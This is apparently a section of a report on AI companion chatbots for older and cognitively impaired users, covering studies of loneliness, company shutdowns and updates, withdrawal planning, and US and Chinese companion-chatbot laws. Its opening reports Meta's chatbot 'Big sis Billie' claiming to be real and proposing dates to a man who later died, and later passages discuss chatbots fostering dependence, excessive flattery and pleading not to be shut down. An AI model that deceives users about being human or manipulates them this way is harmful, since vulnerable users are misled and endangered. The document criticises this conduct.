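Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots call themselves real. According to Horwitz, it said only that the chatbot wasn't Jenner and didn't claim to be her. Meta's internal rules for chatbots placed no limit on claiming to be a real person or proposing to meet. After Reuters asked about the rules, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic roleplay with children. As of August 2025, it had not changed the passages that allowed romantic roleplay with adults or false information. Four months after the death, Big sis Billie was still suggesting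 to a Reuters reporter that they go on dates at a real bar near Penn Station.

### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment with 981 adults, who were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT with text or one of two voices and to have different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day were lonelier at the end, more emotionally dependent on it, and less sociable with other people. The voices seemed to have some advantage over text at low levels of use, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

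Participants were randomly assigned a type of chatbot and a topic, but they largely chose how long to talk. Heavy use may therefore have made them lonely, loneliness may have made them talk more, or both could have happened in the same person.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2025) reported a more positive result in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. Talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did. Participants in a follow-up felt less lonely over a week of use. The two findings are compatible, because a conversation can help someone that evening even if a habit of such conversations leaves them worse off a month later. A one-week study is too short to show whether that happens.

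None of these studies reports separate results for people with cognitive disabilities. The man in Meng and colleagues' study found a chatbot easier to talk to than people. He may have been withdrawing from people or getting real relief, but the study didn't measure loneliness. There is almost no evidence of either harm or benefit for people with moderate or severe impairment.

### Users with little company to displace

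Many users have hardly anyone for a machine to replace, which is one reply to critics who fear that machines will take the place of people. If a widower's only regular visitor is a carer who stays for twenty minutes, two hours with a chatbot may replace time he used to spend watching television.

People with little human support may not be the ones who benefit most from AI companions. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. People with fewer social ties were more likely to use it for companionship. Companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing, particularly when it was intensive and the user had little human support. The survey can't show which came first, and these users might have felt even worse without the app, but the results don't support the idea that a chatbot makes up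 for a lack of human support.

How much a device displaces human contact also depends on what it does. Robot pets seem to have prompted some conversations with staff and visitors. A talking companion competes more directly with visitors because it also offers conversation. But it could be designed to connect users with other people. If a user says he misses his brother, for example, it could offer to ring his brother.

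Relatives or managers may also cut visits because the user seems to have company. Chat records would show only that the user was chatting more, so researchers and care homes would need to count visits and calls before and after the user gets the assistant, and ask relatives why any visits or calls stopped.

One reply to the worry that an assistant will displace human company is that some users have none. These users benefit more from the assistant, but losing it also harms them more, which is a reason to plan how the service will end.

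### When the service ends or changes

Moxie, a small talking robot priced at $799, helped children aged about 5 to 10 practise social and emotional skills. Some of its users were autistic. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, told customers that a funding round had collapsed and it was closing. Moxie relied on the company's servers to hold a conversation, so without them the robot would lose its main functions. Embodied sent parents a letter to help them explain this to their children. It later released OpenMoxie, software that lets families with the skill to install it run the robot from a home computer.

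Losing an assistant can distress adults too. In *Deletion, departure, death*, Banks (2024) surveyed 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023. Some were indifferent, while others grieved as they would for a person. Users who chose to respond probably cared about the app more than most, so the survey doesn't show how common such grief is.

A service can also change while keeping its name. In 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, and some users said their companion had lost its personality too. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model, but after complaints it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. A user with dementia may be unable to tell anyone that her assistant no longer seems familiar. She might stop answering it, and staff might put this down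 to her illness.

The closest evidence from people with dementia comes from a New Zealand trial of Paro, a robot seal, in which depression scores rose after the researchers took Paro away. The trial was too small to do more than suggest a risk.

A responsible withdrawal plan has to exist before the first sale, because a company that has run out of money can't pay for one. It would include:

- money held by a third party, enough to keep the servers running for perhaps six months after the company fails;
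- early notice to the user in plain words, and to whoever supports her, with separate notice to any care home;
- a basic mode that works without the company's servers, so that reminders and calls for help continue;
- a copy of the user's routines and settings that another product can read, followed by deletion of the emotional data;
- a trial of the replacement while the old assistant still works;
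- somebody who checks on the user's mood, sleep and eating in the weeks afterwards.

When releasing a major update, the supplier could keep the old voice and manner available and let users compare them with the new ones. The assistant shouldn't beg to stay or say it is dying, because users might believe it and blame themselves.

Memory loss makes it harder to say goodbye to an assistant. A woman who has forgotten being told about the loss of her robot cat may ask every day where it is, and a full explanation could make her grieve again each time. Staff could give a short, true answer, such as "It stopped working. You were very fond of it, weren't you?" If she never asks, nobody needs to raise it. Staff could sometimes keep the silent robot in her room, as long as she enjoys holding it and isn't worried that it won't wake up.

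### What companion chatbot laws require

California, New York and China now regulate chatbots that form relationships with their users. California's rules come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), and New York's from Article 47 of its business law, which AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces. The full text of China's Interim Measures is available in Japanese translation as City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). All three sets of rules are in force, and for adults they compare as follows:

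| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 | 15 July 2026 |
| Notice that it is AI | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | At the start, once a day at most, then every three hours of continuing use | For all users, with further reminders at signs of dependence |
| Reminder about time spent | None | None | Every two hours of continuous use |
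| Crisis response | Refer suicidal users to a crisis service | Refer suicidal users to a crisis service | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Emotional dependence | No rule | No rule | Ban on inducing it through excessive pandering that damages real relationships |
| End of service | No rule | No rule | Advance notice if possible, otherwise a public notice |

California's disclosure test works poorly for these users because a company owes no notice if a reasonable person would realise that the chatbot is software, even if a user with dementia does not. New York's test suits that user better because it requires notice whatever the user believes. The lawmaker Alex Bores explained in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that the reminder is meant to interrupt growing attachment, but it repeats only every three hours. Wongbandue's entire exchange with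 Big sis Billie ran to about a thousand words, so in a short chat he could have seen only the opening notice. Interruptions can also hurt users, and one man told Meng and colleagues that he felt a chatbot was pushing him away.

The American crisis rules cover suicide and self-harm, and under them users get a number to call. That isn't enough for someone who can't manage a phone. China's rule brings in another person, though the user loses some privacy as a result. It also applies when a user is losing a large amount of money, which is useful for someone who is easy to cheat.

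The definitions would leave out most simple prompting devices. New York's definition covers systems that simulate a human-like relationship, remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and sustain a personal dialogue. Paul's companion robot could well meet that description, but a handwashing prompter wouldn't. The definition also mentions emotion recognition, including from text, which EU law leaves out. California exempts stand-alone smart speakers only if they don't sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to stir emotion, so an assistant that chats with Nora about her late husband could lose the exemption.

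China's ban on inducing dependence protects adults of any age. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) links the two-hour reminder to users who show signs of dependence, but under the full text of the Measures it applies to everyone. Providers must also give older people guidance on healthy use, display risks prominently and answer their requests for help. The Measures forbid virtual relatives and partners for minors but not for older people, so a company could still offer Nora a simulated John. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, about US$30,000, and applies only when a violation has harmed someone's life or health.

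The strictest American rules protect children. California's Adam's Law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. From July 2027, when a user is under 18, companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or capable of emotion, simulating romantic interest, flattering the user excessively, or encouraging the user to rely on it for emotional support. By default, a child can talk to it for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Adults get these protections only if the company applies them to everyone instead of checking ages.

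New York followed with a law on 28 October 2026. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that the law prohibits a dozen kinds of unsafe feature for users under 18 from 1 January 2027. The prohibited features include pretending to be human and building emotional dependency, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

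Neither the American protections for younger people nor China's extra duties towards older people cover a 30-year-old woman with Down's syndrome. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the Chinese Measures for sorting vulnerable people by a single criterion and propose also considering mental condition.

That would close the gap, but companies would have to find out who has a disability, and many disabled adults would object to telling them. Copying the children's rules would also be insulting, because a man who holds down a job doesn't need his mother's permission to chat for more than an hour. It is better to let users make their own choices about time limits and contact with relatives, with support if they want it.

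A ban on chatbots claiming to be human would restrict adults much less, and it could cover everyone without requiring a diagnosis. People could still enjoy romantic fiction, as long as the chatbot dropped the role when someone sincerely asked whether it was real, as Wongbandue did several times.
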